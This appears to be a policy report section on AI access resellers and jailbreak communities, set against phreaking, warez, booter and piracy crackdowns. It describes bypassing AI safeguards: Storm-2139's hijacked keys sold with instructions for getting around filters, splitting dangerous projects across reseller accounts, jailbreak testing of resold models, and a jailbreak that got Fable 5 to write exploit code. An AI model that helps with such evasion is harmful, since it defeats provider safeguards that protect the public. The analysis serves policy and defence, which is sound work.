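The available evidence suggests that most of these customers want ordinary service, though no survey covers them all. Unit 42 finds that many are developers looking for cheap access. Qian describes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and the CISPA audit found resellers' addresses in the code for 187 academic papers. Providers therefore shouldn't assume that every resold request is an attempt to do something dangerous.

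For the same reason, a large drop in reselling might barely reduce the number of dangerous requests. If a provider closed 20,000 accounts used by students and programmers, it would protect its revenue and make distillation harder. But it might not stop the few customers who want help with malware, because they may care less about price and can afford a more expensive reseller.

Reselling weakens some safeguards much more than others. As long as the request reaches the genuine model, the provider still receives the text and can refuse or filter it. A customer who wants a forbidden answer still needs a jailbreak, or a seller who offers a jailbroken chatbot. Qian goes too far in writing that the reseller controls inference, the running of the model, for these customers. The reseller controls where the request goes, but the provider runs the model for any request that reaches it.

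When access is resold, the provider can no longer link a request to a person. A reseller may send questions from hundreds of strangers through one account, or spread one person's questions over many accounts. Someone could divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts, and the provider would have trouble seeing that they belonged together. If the provider bans an account, the reseller moves everyone to another, including the person who caused the ban. Identity checks therefore work least well on the people a provider would most want to check.

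Payments from the many harmless customers keep resellers in business, and their requests make those of the few dangerous customers harder to spot. A person planning an attack would have trouble setting up a supply of false accounts alone, but can rent access through a reseller for a few yuan.

When the reseller substitutes another model, the provider's safeguards no longer apply. The CISPA researchers tried several jailbreaks on the three services and found that the answers were sometimes more harmful than the official model's and sometimes less. With one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. The lower score may reflect weaker reasoning rather than better safeguards, since a model that reasons less may also give less useful help to a criminal. A safety researcher who tests a resold model may therefore publish results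 about the wrong model.

Ordinary customers face a more immediate risk. A programmer who buys cheap access sends the reseller every prompt, often including an employer's code, and cannot know who keeps a copy. Customers can become victims of the market they buy from, like the people who paid $150 a month to a sham phone company.

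## Arrests, prosecutions and warnings

Arresting a member of a circumvention community removes someone whose work others may depend on. It may also frighten people the police haven't caught and lead members to suspect one another of informing. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a community may replace an imprisoned leader within weeks, and an undercover agent can ruin members' trust without anyone going to prison.

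### How AT&T chose whom to prosecute

To prosecute blue box users, AT&T first had to find them, and in the early 1960s it had little idea how many there were. In 1964 it began Greenstar, a secret program that scanned long-distance calls in several cities for signs of fraud. According to Lapsley's *Exploding the Phone*, the program checked about 33 million calls before it ended in 1970, and recorded part of at least 1.5 million of them for staff to listen to. The public learned of Greenstar only in 1975, from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*.

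Greenstar could help AT&T catch phreaks, but it couldn't deter those who didn't know about it. AT&T also couldn't be sure that courts would accept the recordings, because federal law restricted the interception of calls. Bookmakers made good test cases because they made many calls and a jury was less likely to pity them than a blind student who whistled into the phone. In 1968 a federal appeals court overturned a Miami bookmaker's conviction because of such recordings, then reheard the case and reinstated the conviction. A decade later, AT&T told Kleinfield that it taped only a small part of a call, once it was certain of fraud.

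Rosenbaum told Nieman Storyboard that before his 1971 article, neither AT&T nor the federal authorities wanted people to know how vulnerable the network was, so no arrest got much attention. The lack of publicity kept some people from learning about blue boxes, but also from learning about the penalties.

The Esquire article made John Draper, known as Captain Crunch, an obvious target. The FBI arrested him in California in May 1972, and a court gave him five years' probation. The FBI arrested him again in 1976, and he spent about four months in the federal prison at Lompoc. In 1977 police in Pennsylvania arrested him a third time. Neither probation nor prison had stopped him, and he has said he taught other inmates at Lompoc how to make free calls. But Draper was unusually devoted to phreaking, and we can't tell from his record how many less committed people gave it up after reading about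 him.

AT&T sometimes stopped people without arresting them. Kleinfield reports that New York Telephone seized about 35 blue boxes after it installed new detection equipment. The company never caught the three blue box owners who sold calls to poor people in the city, but they quit once it billed their customers.

### Operation Sundevil and the backlash

The US Secret Service, by contrast, sought publicity for Operation Sundevil, a series of raids that its agents and local police carried out in about a dozen cities in early May 1990. Sterling (1992), in *The Hacker Crackdown*, explains that the main targets were people who traded stolen credit card numbers and telephone codes, rather than people who broke into computers. Agents seized about 40 computers, some 25 of which ran bulletin boards, and 23,000 floppy disks, but made only a handful of arrests. A Secret Service official announced that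 the agency was "sending a clear message" to hackers who trusted in their anonymity.

When agents seized a teenager's computer, he was punished immediately, without a trial. This made the raids frightening, but agents also took property from people who were never charged.

Two other cases that year turned this into a public controversy. In March, in a separate investigation, agents had raided Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games. They took the draft of a new rulebook and the computer that ran the company's bulletin board, but never charged the company. In July, prosecutors in Chicago tried Craig Neidorf, a student who edited the hacker magazine *Phrack*, for publishing a phone company's document about the emergency 911 system. The phone company had valued the document at $79,449. Prosecutors dropped the case within days, after the defense showed that anyone could order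 similar information from a phone industry catalog for $13.

That same month, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the writer John Perry Barlow founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend civil liberties online. It supported a lawsuit by Steve Jackson Games, and in 1993 a federal judge awarded the company and the other plaintiffs about $50,000 in damages, plus legal costs. Later defendants could call experienced lawyers, and investigators had reason to be more careful about what they seized.

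Three years after the Operation Sundevil raids, street sellers of stolen codes in Los Angeles were still drawing crowds. This isn't a fair test of the raids, because they targeted hackers rather than street sellers, but hackers did supply some of the codes.

### Three operations against the warez scene

Prosecutors who wanted to pursue the warez scene first needed a law that covered people who gave software away. In 1994 a federal judge dismissed a case against David LaMacchia, an MIT student whose bulletin board offered commercial programs for free, because he hadn't made any money from it. Congress changed the law in 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act, which made large-scale copying a crime even without a profit.

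Three operations followed between 2001 and 2005:

| Operation | Date of raids | Searches | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buccaneer | December 2001 | About 70, in six countries | 16 US convictions by October 2002, with 13 prison terms of up to 46 months |
| Fastlink | April 2004 | More than 120, in 11 countries | About 60 US convictions by 2009 |
| Site Down | June 2005 | 70 in the US, and others in 10 more countries | Four arrests on the day, and three prison terms in its Copy Cat branch |

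Operation Buccaneer ended an 18-month undercover investigation of the release group DrinkOrDie. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Buccaneer* called the resulting prison terms the longest any US court had imposed for internet piracy. Hew Griffiths, who had helped lead DrinkOrDie from his home in Australia, fought extradition for years before a US court gave him a longer sentence of 51 months in 2007.

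Site Down targeted the groups and servers that supplied everyone else. *DOJ Hits Warez Networks* (Mark, 2005) reports that agents dismantled at least eight distribution networks and seized pirated works worth an estimated $50 million. That estimate presumably reflects the works' retail price rather than their publishers' losses.

Even a successful investigation may leave important people in place. Basamanowicz (2011), in *Release Groups & Digital Copyright Piracy*, used court records from Operation Copy Cat, a branch of Site Down in northern California, to work out which members had used which servers. Three people went to prison, but as many as five others who were just as well connected did not. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, because a sentence also depends on the evidence, the defendant's plea and any help the defendant gives investigators. But if prison is meant to remove the people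 a network most needs, the courts may have left more of them free than they imprisoned. The records also leave out anyone the police never identified.

Most members ran little risk of arrest. According to Basamanowicz, the three operations led to well over 100 arrests. The index of releases that Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois studied contained 3,164 groups active between 2003 and 2009. If those groups averaged three members each, and nobody belonged to more than one, police had arrested roughly one member in a hundred. The true risk was somewhat higher because groups changed their names and people belonged to several, and it was much higher in the famous groups that investigators pursued. But an ordinary courier had little chance of getting caught, and criminologists generally find that this chance deters people more than the length of the sentence.

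### What happened to the supply of releases

The raids frightened people at first. One week after Buccaneer, an 18-year-old programmer with four years in the scene said that "every scene is at a standstill" (Lemos, 2001, *FBI raids cripple software pirates*).

In August 2020, police in several countries raided people and servers connected to SPARKS, a group that released films and television shows. SiliconANGLE (2020) reports that the piracy scene put out 1,944 releases on August 19. A week later, one day after the first raids, it put out 168, a fall of 91 percent. By the end of the month, no new games or e-books appeared on some days.

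US prosecutors had accused only three members of SPARKS, who could hardly have produced nine tenths of the scene's output. TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020) reports that police were believed to have taken down dozens of topsites and that many more stopped operating as a precaution. Most of the drop therefore came from the loss of these servers and from fear. Both effects were temporary, and output was almost back to normal five months after the raids, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Pirate’ Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021).

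A few months of reduced piracy help a studio with a new film, since most of its income arrives soon after release. But they aren't a lasting reduction, and the earlier raids didn't produce one either. In *Police Operations 3.0*, Décary-Hétu (2014) examined several large international operations using an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after an event. He found no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

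His result is consistent with the collapse of 2020, because a sharp drop followed by a recovery can disappear in a series that covers several years. It also doesn't prove that the earlier raids changed nothing. A group that broke up and re-formed under two new names would increase the count of groups, and a count of files doesn't show whether releases came out later or whether skilled crackers had retired.

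Studies of drug markets on the dark web, where researchers can track individual sellers and prices, also suggest that trade recovers quickly after police crackdowns. Police closed the first big market, Silk Road, in October 2013. Within six weeks, the number of dealers had doubled on one rival market and more than quadrupled on another. In November 2014, police in 17 countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets in Operation Onymous. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that the operation's effect lasted less than two months.

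The study also tested the well-known theory that enforcement works like a tax, because dealers charge more for taking a bigger risk and customers then buy less. Prices didn't rise after Onymous, even though many dealers retired. Apparently, the dealers who stayed either didn't think the risk had grown enough to charge more for it or had too many competitors to raise prices.

The warez scene's recovery after 2020 suggests that its members don't quit for long, although most of them work for recognition and might quit more readily than dealers, who need the income. Members who stop while others continue lose their standing, and when few groups are active, it is easier to be the first to release something.

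### Undercover agents and closed doors

Police can make members of a community distrust one another by infiltrating it. eWeek reports that in Operation Bandwidth, announced on the same day as Buccaneer, US federal agents ran their own warez site for two years. Afterward, anyone with an account on a topsite had to consider that its owner might be an agent.

Some evidence suggests that this sort of doubt does more damage than arrests alone. *Les interventions policières sur les facilitateurs du crime* (Fraser, Chauvin and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of Reddit posts about two operations against drug markets, Hyperion and Bayonet. Bayonet had the greater impact, mainly because it took effect faster and caused more uncertainty. During Bayonet, Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for about a month, so its users couldn't know what the police had learned about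 them.

Still, *Like aspirin for arthritis*, another study of forum posts, found that police crackdowns deterred users of these markets only slightly, and only under some conditions. Most of the users who described their reactions said they had moved to another market or changed their methods. People may not do what they say on a forum, and those who quit have little reason to keep posting, so the study may undercount them.

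An arrest can build trust, as Al Gilbertson's did with the phreaks who telephoned him that evening. But over time, communities responded to arrests and undercover agents by vetting people more carefully.

The warez scene removed contact details from its information files and also took other precautions. Eve describes topsites that hide their real location behind other servers and admit each user only from a known internet address. If members detect a police officer, the officer is banned from the whole scene for life. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni cite several studies in which street drug dealers similarly responded to crackdowns by selling only to people they knew.

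A closed community has trouble recruiting, so it must miss out on some talent. But outsiders also learn less about what it is doing, which would matter a great deal for AI. Most jailbreakers still post in public, where a provider's staff can read the prompts and fix the weaknesses they exploit. If police began arresting people for posting jailbreaks, many would probably stop. Those who continued would have a strong reason to share their best work only in private groups, and the provider might not find out about a jailbreak until somebody had used it to do harm.

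### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action against AI resellers is a civil suit by Microsoft. In July 2024 the company discovered that people were using keys stolen from its customers to make forbidden images. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). By then a judge had allowed Microsoft to seize a website the company considered essential to the operation.

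Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the tools. The providers adapted and sold them, often at several levels of service and price, together with access to hijacked accounts and instructions for getting around the AI safeguards. Many users wanted nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

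In February 2025 Microsoft named four men it accused of running the operation: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. The company said it was preparing to refer members to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

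The members' reaction is some of the clearest evidence of how exposure affects such a community. They speculated in their own channels about who the unnamed defendants were, and one posted what seemed to be Yadegarnia's LinkedIn profile. Others published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers then received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. In one, sent the day after the papers became public, the sender accused "Drago", the nickname Microsoft attributes to Krysiak, of using and selling stolen access. The sender of another described a rival service with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of lying about where their keys came from.

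Microsoft presents this as proof of a powerful deterrent. The emails show that some members were frightened and disloyal, but an informer may also want to get rid of a competitor. The emails don't show that anyone stopped selling, and Microsoft has not published figures on stolen keys before and after the suit. The stolen-key cases that Mandiant handled show that the wider trade continued.

The outcome for the defendants is also unclear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, describes the seizure in this case but mentions no arrest or judgment. It does report criminal cases after some other operations. Microsoft seized the websites of Fake ONNX, a service for stealing passwords, in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sent members of the group to prison 15 months later. Its action against a similar service, RaccoonO365,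 in September 2025 led to arrests in Nigeria that December. Criminal cases can therefore follow a civil suit, but they depend on police in the countries where the defendants live, and none of the four men Microsoft named appears to live in the US.

Sellers in China seem to worry even less about American courts. Feldman reports that in November 2026 resellers in Beijing were still taking payment through WeChat and Alipay, which link payments to real people, whereas the members of Storm-2139 used nicknames.

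### Which laws reach thieves, resellers and jailbreakers

Stealing an account breaks many laws at once. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized access to computers. A company can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year, and Microsoft spent far more than that on its investigation. The complaint also invokes a copyright law against breaking digital locks, trademark law, a racketeering law written for organized crime, and two kinds of claim under Virginia law.

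Three of the defendants got into Microsoft's systems but apparently made no content that the company forbids. Microsoft sued them anyway, because using a stolen key is illegal whatever the user asks for.

| Conduct | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Using or selling stolen keys | A crime under computer and fraud laws |
| Reselling accounts opened with stolen cards | Fraud, and a breach of the provider's terms |
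| Reselling access bought honestly | Usually a breach of the provider's terms |
| Jailbreaking a model through one's own account | Usually a breach of terms, though the result may be illegal |
| Publishing a jailbreak prompt | Generally lawful, unless it is meant to help with a particular crime |

A jailbreaker who pays for his own account is hard to prosecute for unauthorized access, because the provider has authorized him. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police sergeant who had searched a license plate database for money hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he had used it for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreaker can similarly argue that he may send the model any text he likes, and that the provider's complaint is about what he sent.

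Microsoft's copyright claim could weaken that defense. The company argues that its filters are copyrighted software, and that the defendants bypassed them to reach parts of the system that were otherwise off limits. If a court agreed, a paying customer who tricked a filter might also be violating copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls. But the defendants had stolen keys as well, so a judge could rule against them without deciding whether jailbreaking alone is illegal.

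Breaching the provider's terms is a weaker basis for a lawsuit. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers from working around technical limits or renting the service to others. The company can close a customer's account for doing either, but it would struggle to show much financial loss if the customer had paid for everything they used.

Publishing a prompt is further still from a crime, because a prompt is text and the First Amendment protects most publication, including much dangerous information. Still, California made it a crime to distribute plans for devices that cheated the phone company, and in 1972 the magazine *Ramparts* had to withdraw an issue that contained some. That law covered a narrow kind of device with one obvious victim, the phone company. A law against jailbreak prompts would have to distinguish harmful uses, such as getting a recipe for malware, from harmless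 ones, such as rewriting "Baby Got Back" in Middle English, even though the same prompt might work for both.

Prosecutors often don't need such a law, since they can charge people for what they do with the answers. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man who had created malware with the help of chatbots, hiding his purpose from them. This approach spares hobbyists, but it applies only after someone has committed or attempted another crime. The person who wrote the prompt may never have met the person who misused it.

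Congress could change the law, as it did after a court dismissed the case against LaMacchia. Investigators would then face the same problem as in 1990, because the people easiest to find would be those who publish under a well-known name, and many of them want the provider to fix the weakness. A prosecution like Neidorf's could make them sympathetic defendants and discourage others from reporting what they find.

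### Visits and warning letters

Police have tried milder measures with young people who are just starting to break the law. In August 2015 the UK's National Crime Agency arrested six people on suspicion of using Lizard Stresser, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. Officers also visited about 50 addresses linked to registered customers whom they didn't suspect of attacking anyone. About a third of the people they identified were under 20.

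It is hard to tell what such a visit achieves, because most teenagers who dabble in computer crime would probably stop anyway, and British police have also closed attack-for-hire sites and run advertisements aimed at the sites' customers. A fair test would compare the teenagers who were visited with a similar group whom the police left alone.

Petrosino and colleagues (2010) reviewed 29 trials on ordinary juvenile crime, which randomly assigned more than 7,000 young offenders to formal processing by the courts or to a milder response, such as release or counseling. Formal processing did not reduce later offending and may have increased it slightly. Few of these offenders had committed computer crimes, but the result gives police little reason to prosecute a curious 16-year-old when a conversation might be enough.

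Warnings can also reach far more people than arrests. In 2009 France passed a law under which people who repeatedly shared pirated files could lose their internet connection after a series of warnings. Danaher and colleagues (2014) compared sales in Apple's iTunes store in France with those in five other European countries. They estimated that the law raised French song sales by 22.5 percent and album sales by 25 percent. The increase began while France was still debating the law, before anyone had received a warning, so publicity about the threat must have caused much of it.

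The French law targeted ordinary downloaders, who had a legal store to turn to and no reputation at stake. Many jailbreakers are more like these downloaders than like members of a release group. Most of the accounts that shared early jailbreaks did so only once, and many people try jailbreaking just out of curiosity or for amusement. People this lightly involved might well stop after a warning.

An AI provider can send a warning without involving the police. According to Microsoft's complaint, when the company confirms abuse of its AI service, it emails the customer and usually gives him a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending his access. But the email goes to the account's owner. If someone is using a stolen key, the warning reaches the victim, who may cancel the key. If a reseller opened the account, he can ignore the warning and move his customers to another account, and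 the person who typed the forbidden request never sees the warning.

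## Shutting down services, platforms and models

Police, courts and companies can also shut down the website, forum or AI model that people use, instead of pursuing the users themselves. A shutdown affects every user at once, including people the police could never have traced. But those users can look for a replacement, so the effect depends largely on how good the replacements are and how easy they are to find.

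The best measurements come from booters, sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working, and many customers use them to knock ("boot") an opponent out of an online game. A subscription usually costs $10 to $20 a month, and using it requires no skill. Booters overwhelm a service instead of getting past its barriers, so their customers aren't a circumvention community. But the business resembles the sale of jailbroken chatbots, and researchers can count the attacks, which nobody can yet do for jailbreaks.

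### Measuring a takedown

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses two sets of data. The first comes from honeypots, which imitate the poorly configured servers that booters use to redirect and amplify their traffic. Each honeypot recorded the victim's address whenever a booter used it. The second is the running totals of attacks that most booters display on their websites.

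Attacks were becoming more common throughout this period, and they also rose and fell with the school holidays. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after a takedown could therefore mislead. An interrupted time series, the method Décary-Hétu used to study raids, deals with this by estimating how many attacks there would have been without the takedown. The researchers fitted a model of this form to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

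log(expected attacks) = a + b × week + season + c × D

Here b is the steady trend, growth of about 1 percent a week. D is 1 in the weeks when an intervention is supposed to be having an effect and 0 otherwise, so c measures how far attacks departed from the trend in those weeks. Because the model uses logarithms, exp(c) is the ratio of actual to expected attacks. If c is −0.4, attacks were exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, times the expected number, a fall of 33 percent.

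| Event | c | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −0.360 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −0.275 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | −0.238 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −0.516 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −0.393 | 32% | 10 weeks |

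Webstresser was the largest booter when it was taken down, yet the market recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after the takedown, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police, who had led it. The effects of the two broader interventions lasted much longer. HackForums, a large hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised. This didn't close any booters, but it made them harder to find and left customers without a place to compare them.

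One weakness of the table is that it omits events that weren't followed by a drop in attacks, such as the 24-month sentence another booter's operator received in April 2017. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched those periods to events in the news.

Some of the periods also overlap with other events. The 13 weeks after the HackForums closure include an international operation against booter customers, with 34 arrests. The eight weeks after the Mirai sentencing last until the FBI's seizures, so attacks were already far below the trend when the FBI acted. The seizures clearly did some damage, because they closed two of the three largest booters and the booters' own totals dropped. But part of the 32 percent may be due to a slump that had begun two months earlier.

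*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the same seizures using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned under a new web address.

Companies can cut off a booter's income as well as its website. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. AI resellers in Beijing also depend on payment services, WeChat and Alipay, but an American provider can't count on Chinese payment companies to cut them off.

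### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, compared four separate counts of attacks before and after. They used the same kind of model as the earlier study, and converting their coefficients into percentages gives smaller falls than the raw totals suggest:

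| Source of the count | Weekly attacks, before and after | Raw fall | Fall in the model | Fall in the model at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% | Not significant |
| NETSCOUT, a network company (UDP attacks, the type most linked to booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% | 18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% | Not significant |

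Two of the four counts fell by about as much at Christmas 2021, when police had taken nothing down, as they did a year later. Vu and colleagues accept that the season may have caused part of the 2022 fall, which would make the fall an upper limit on the takedown's effect. They put the fall at 20 to 40 percent, and it was over within about six weeks. The FBI seized more than three times as many domains in 2022 as in 2018, but the effect lasted no longer.

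Twenty-five of the 48 seized booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept their name and changed only the ending of the web address. The new sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones, so many customers either didn't find them or no longer trusted them. But the two biggest booters had survived, new ones opened, and the number of attacks recovered.

In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters. Nine of the 11 had already lost a domain in December. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks showed no clear change. The first round had probably driven out the less committed operators, and those who remained had learned to prepare. A booter targeted for the second time typically had its site running about an hour after registering a new domain.

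The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also tried to make customers suspicious of the remaining booters. It set up fake ones that displayed a warning to anyone who registered, and it revealed this in March 2023. The fake sites received only about 7,000 visits in two months. Still, HackForums users warned one another about them and discussed arrest as a real possibility, whereas five years earlier they had mostly dismissed the British police as incompetent. Some booter operators tried to sell their source code or look for legal programming work.

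### Warning people who search for booters

The NCA apparently succeeded with a much cheaper measure, an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK and the US, using an index that started at 100 for both countries in June 2016. During 2017, before the advertisements, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to an almost flat −0.1. Attacks on the UK began to grow again a few months after the advertisements stopped.

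The honeypots record where victims are, not where customers are, so the comparison holds only if most customers attack people in their own country. That is plausible for gamers, who often play against others nearby. But this was one campaign in one country, and something else might have held down attacks on British victims. Vu and colleagues report that police elsewhere in Europe later ran similar advertisements with mixed results.

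If the campaign worked, it was probably by discouraging newcomers, many of whom believed booters were legal. An AI provider or a police force could aim similar advertisements at people who search for cheap access to stolen accounts. They would find it harder to deter jailbreakers this way, because they couldn't honestly threaten most of them with arrest.

### Megaupload and blocked piracy sites

On January 19, 2012, US prosecutors closed Megaupload, a file-hosting site that was one of the world's main sources of pirated films. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. Sales had followed much the same trend in countries with heavy and light Megaupload use before the closure, but afterward they grew more in the countries that had used it most. The researchers estimated that the closure raised two studios' digital revenue by 6.5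 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks.

That is a stronger result than the Webstresser takedown produced, although both operations removed a market leader. One reason may be that the Megaupload case frightened its competitors. Within days, FileSonic, another large host, stopped letting users share files. The studies also measured different things. Some Megaupload users could buy or rent films legally instead, while booter customers had no legal alternative.

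Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found, however, that only the biggest films earned more in theaters after the closure. Most films earned no more, and some medium-sized ones earned less. One possible explanation is that people who watch a pirated copy recommend the film to friends who then pay to see it, and that these recommendations matter less for a film with a huge advertising budget.

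British courts took another approach and ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. The sites stayed online, but customers of those providers could no longer reach them without a workaround. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking by comparing people who had used the blocked sites with people who hadn't:

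| Year | Sites blocked | Effect on people who had used them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay alone | No increase in legal viewing, and more visits to other piracy sites |
| 2013 | 19 | More use of legal subscription services |
| 2014 | 53 | Less piracy, and 7 to 12 percent more use of legal subscription services |

When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, a user could find another site with one search. Finding an alternative took more effort once 53 sites were blocked, and some people found it easier to get a subscription. Others kept pirating, since they could still get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country.

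The film industry's trade association has helped fund the research center where some of these researchers work, which is a reason to be cautious about the favorable results. But an industry seeking support for blocking is unlikely to have welcomed the finding that its first big block achieved nothing.

### Reddit closes its main jailbreak forum

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its largest forum for jailbreaks, on December 18, 2025. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the forum had more than 229,000 users, about 18 times as many as Shen and colleagues had found in an early jailbreak forum. At the same time, the social network X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable.

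Reddit's reason for the ban is poorly documented. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a blog post hostile to the ban, attributes it to a rule against breaking Reddit or interfering with its normal use. That rule is an odd basis for removing prompts aimed at ChatGPT, another company's product. Reddit may have objected to something else the forum's members did, or it may have used the most convenient rule to remove a forum it no longer wanted. RoboRhythms sees the ban as company policy, not a response to a court or government.

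No one seems to have tracked where the members went. They had many options, including Pliny's Discord community and other Reddit forums. Reddit had supplied less than a third of the prompts that Gasmi and colleagues collected in early 2025, so even banning every such forum on Reddit would have left most of the supply in place. In that respect, Reddit's decision resembles the block on The Pirate Bay more than the block on 53 sites.

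Research on hateful forums gives a better idea of what a ban can do. In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, whose members abused overweight people and Black people, respectively. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that many of the members then stopped using their Reddit accounts. Among those who stayed, hate speech fell by at least 80 percent, and the Reddit forums they moved to didn't become more hateful.

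Some groups banned from Reddit moved together to websites they ran themselves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two of them, supporters of Donald Trump and a misogynist community of self-described "incels". Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters who moved posted more hostile and extreme material than before.

A smaller audience is a clear gain when the posts themselves cause the harm, but only a partial one for jailbreaks. With fewer newcomers, fewer people will try jailbreaking out of curiosity, and the HackForums closure suggests that this effect might last for months. But most of those people would have done no harm. Anyone with a serious criminal purpose has more reason to search for the new location, and one such reader is enough to make a jailbreak dangerous. OpenAI also lost a public page where its staff could read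 new jailbreaks without joining anything.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Six months later, a jailbreak led to the removal of an AI model. Claude Fable 5, the model that Pliny claimed to have jailbroken, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

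At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. The ban took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

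Officials gave several reasons. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, instead described a jailbreak of Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had declined to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

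The letter itself stressed a different danger. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. That would be a reason to control a powerful model even if nobody had jailbroken it. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the letter restricted all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited is about military intelligence users from particular countries. The essay adds that the letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

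Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak that had revealed only minor, already known flaws. The company argued that no provider could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so holding every provider to this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

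Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak had given an attacker little new. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards had worked as intended, because the list Anthropic published of what Fable's safeguards should block included writing code to exploit vulnerabilities, which the model had done in Amazon's test.

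The two sides in effect disagreed about whether attackers had substitutes for Fable. If other models could do everything the jailbreak had made possible, attackers could switch to one of them, and removing Fable was like blocking only The Pirate Bay. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick could not have shut down by writing to Anthropic, was among the models that matched Fable's results. If the jailbreak could have led to abilities that only Fable and Mythos had, attackers would have had no substitute, and the shutdown would have protected people for as long as it lasted. The published evidence on this jailbreak, most of which comes from Anthropic, favors the company's position.

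The legal basis was also uncertain. US export controls have traditionally not applied when foreigners use American software over the internet, because the software never leaves the company's machines. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members didn't think existing law covered it. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that the decision hadn't gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to.

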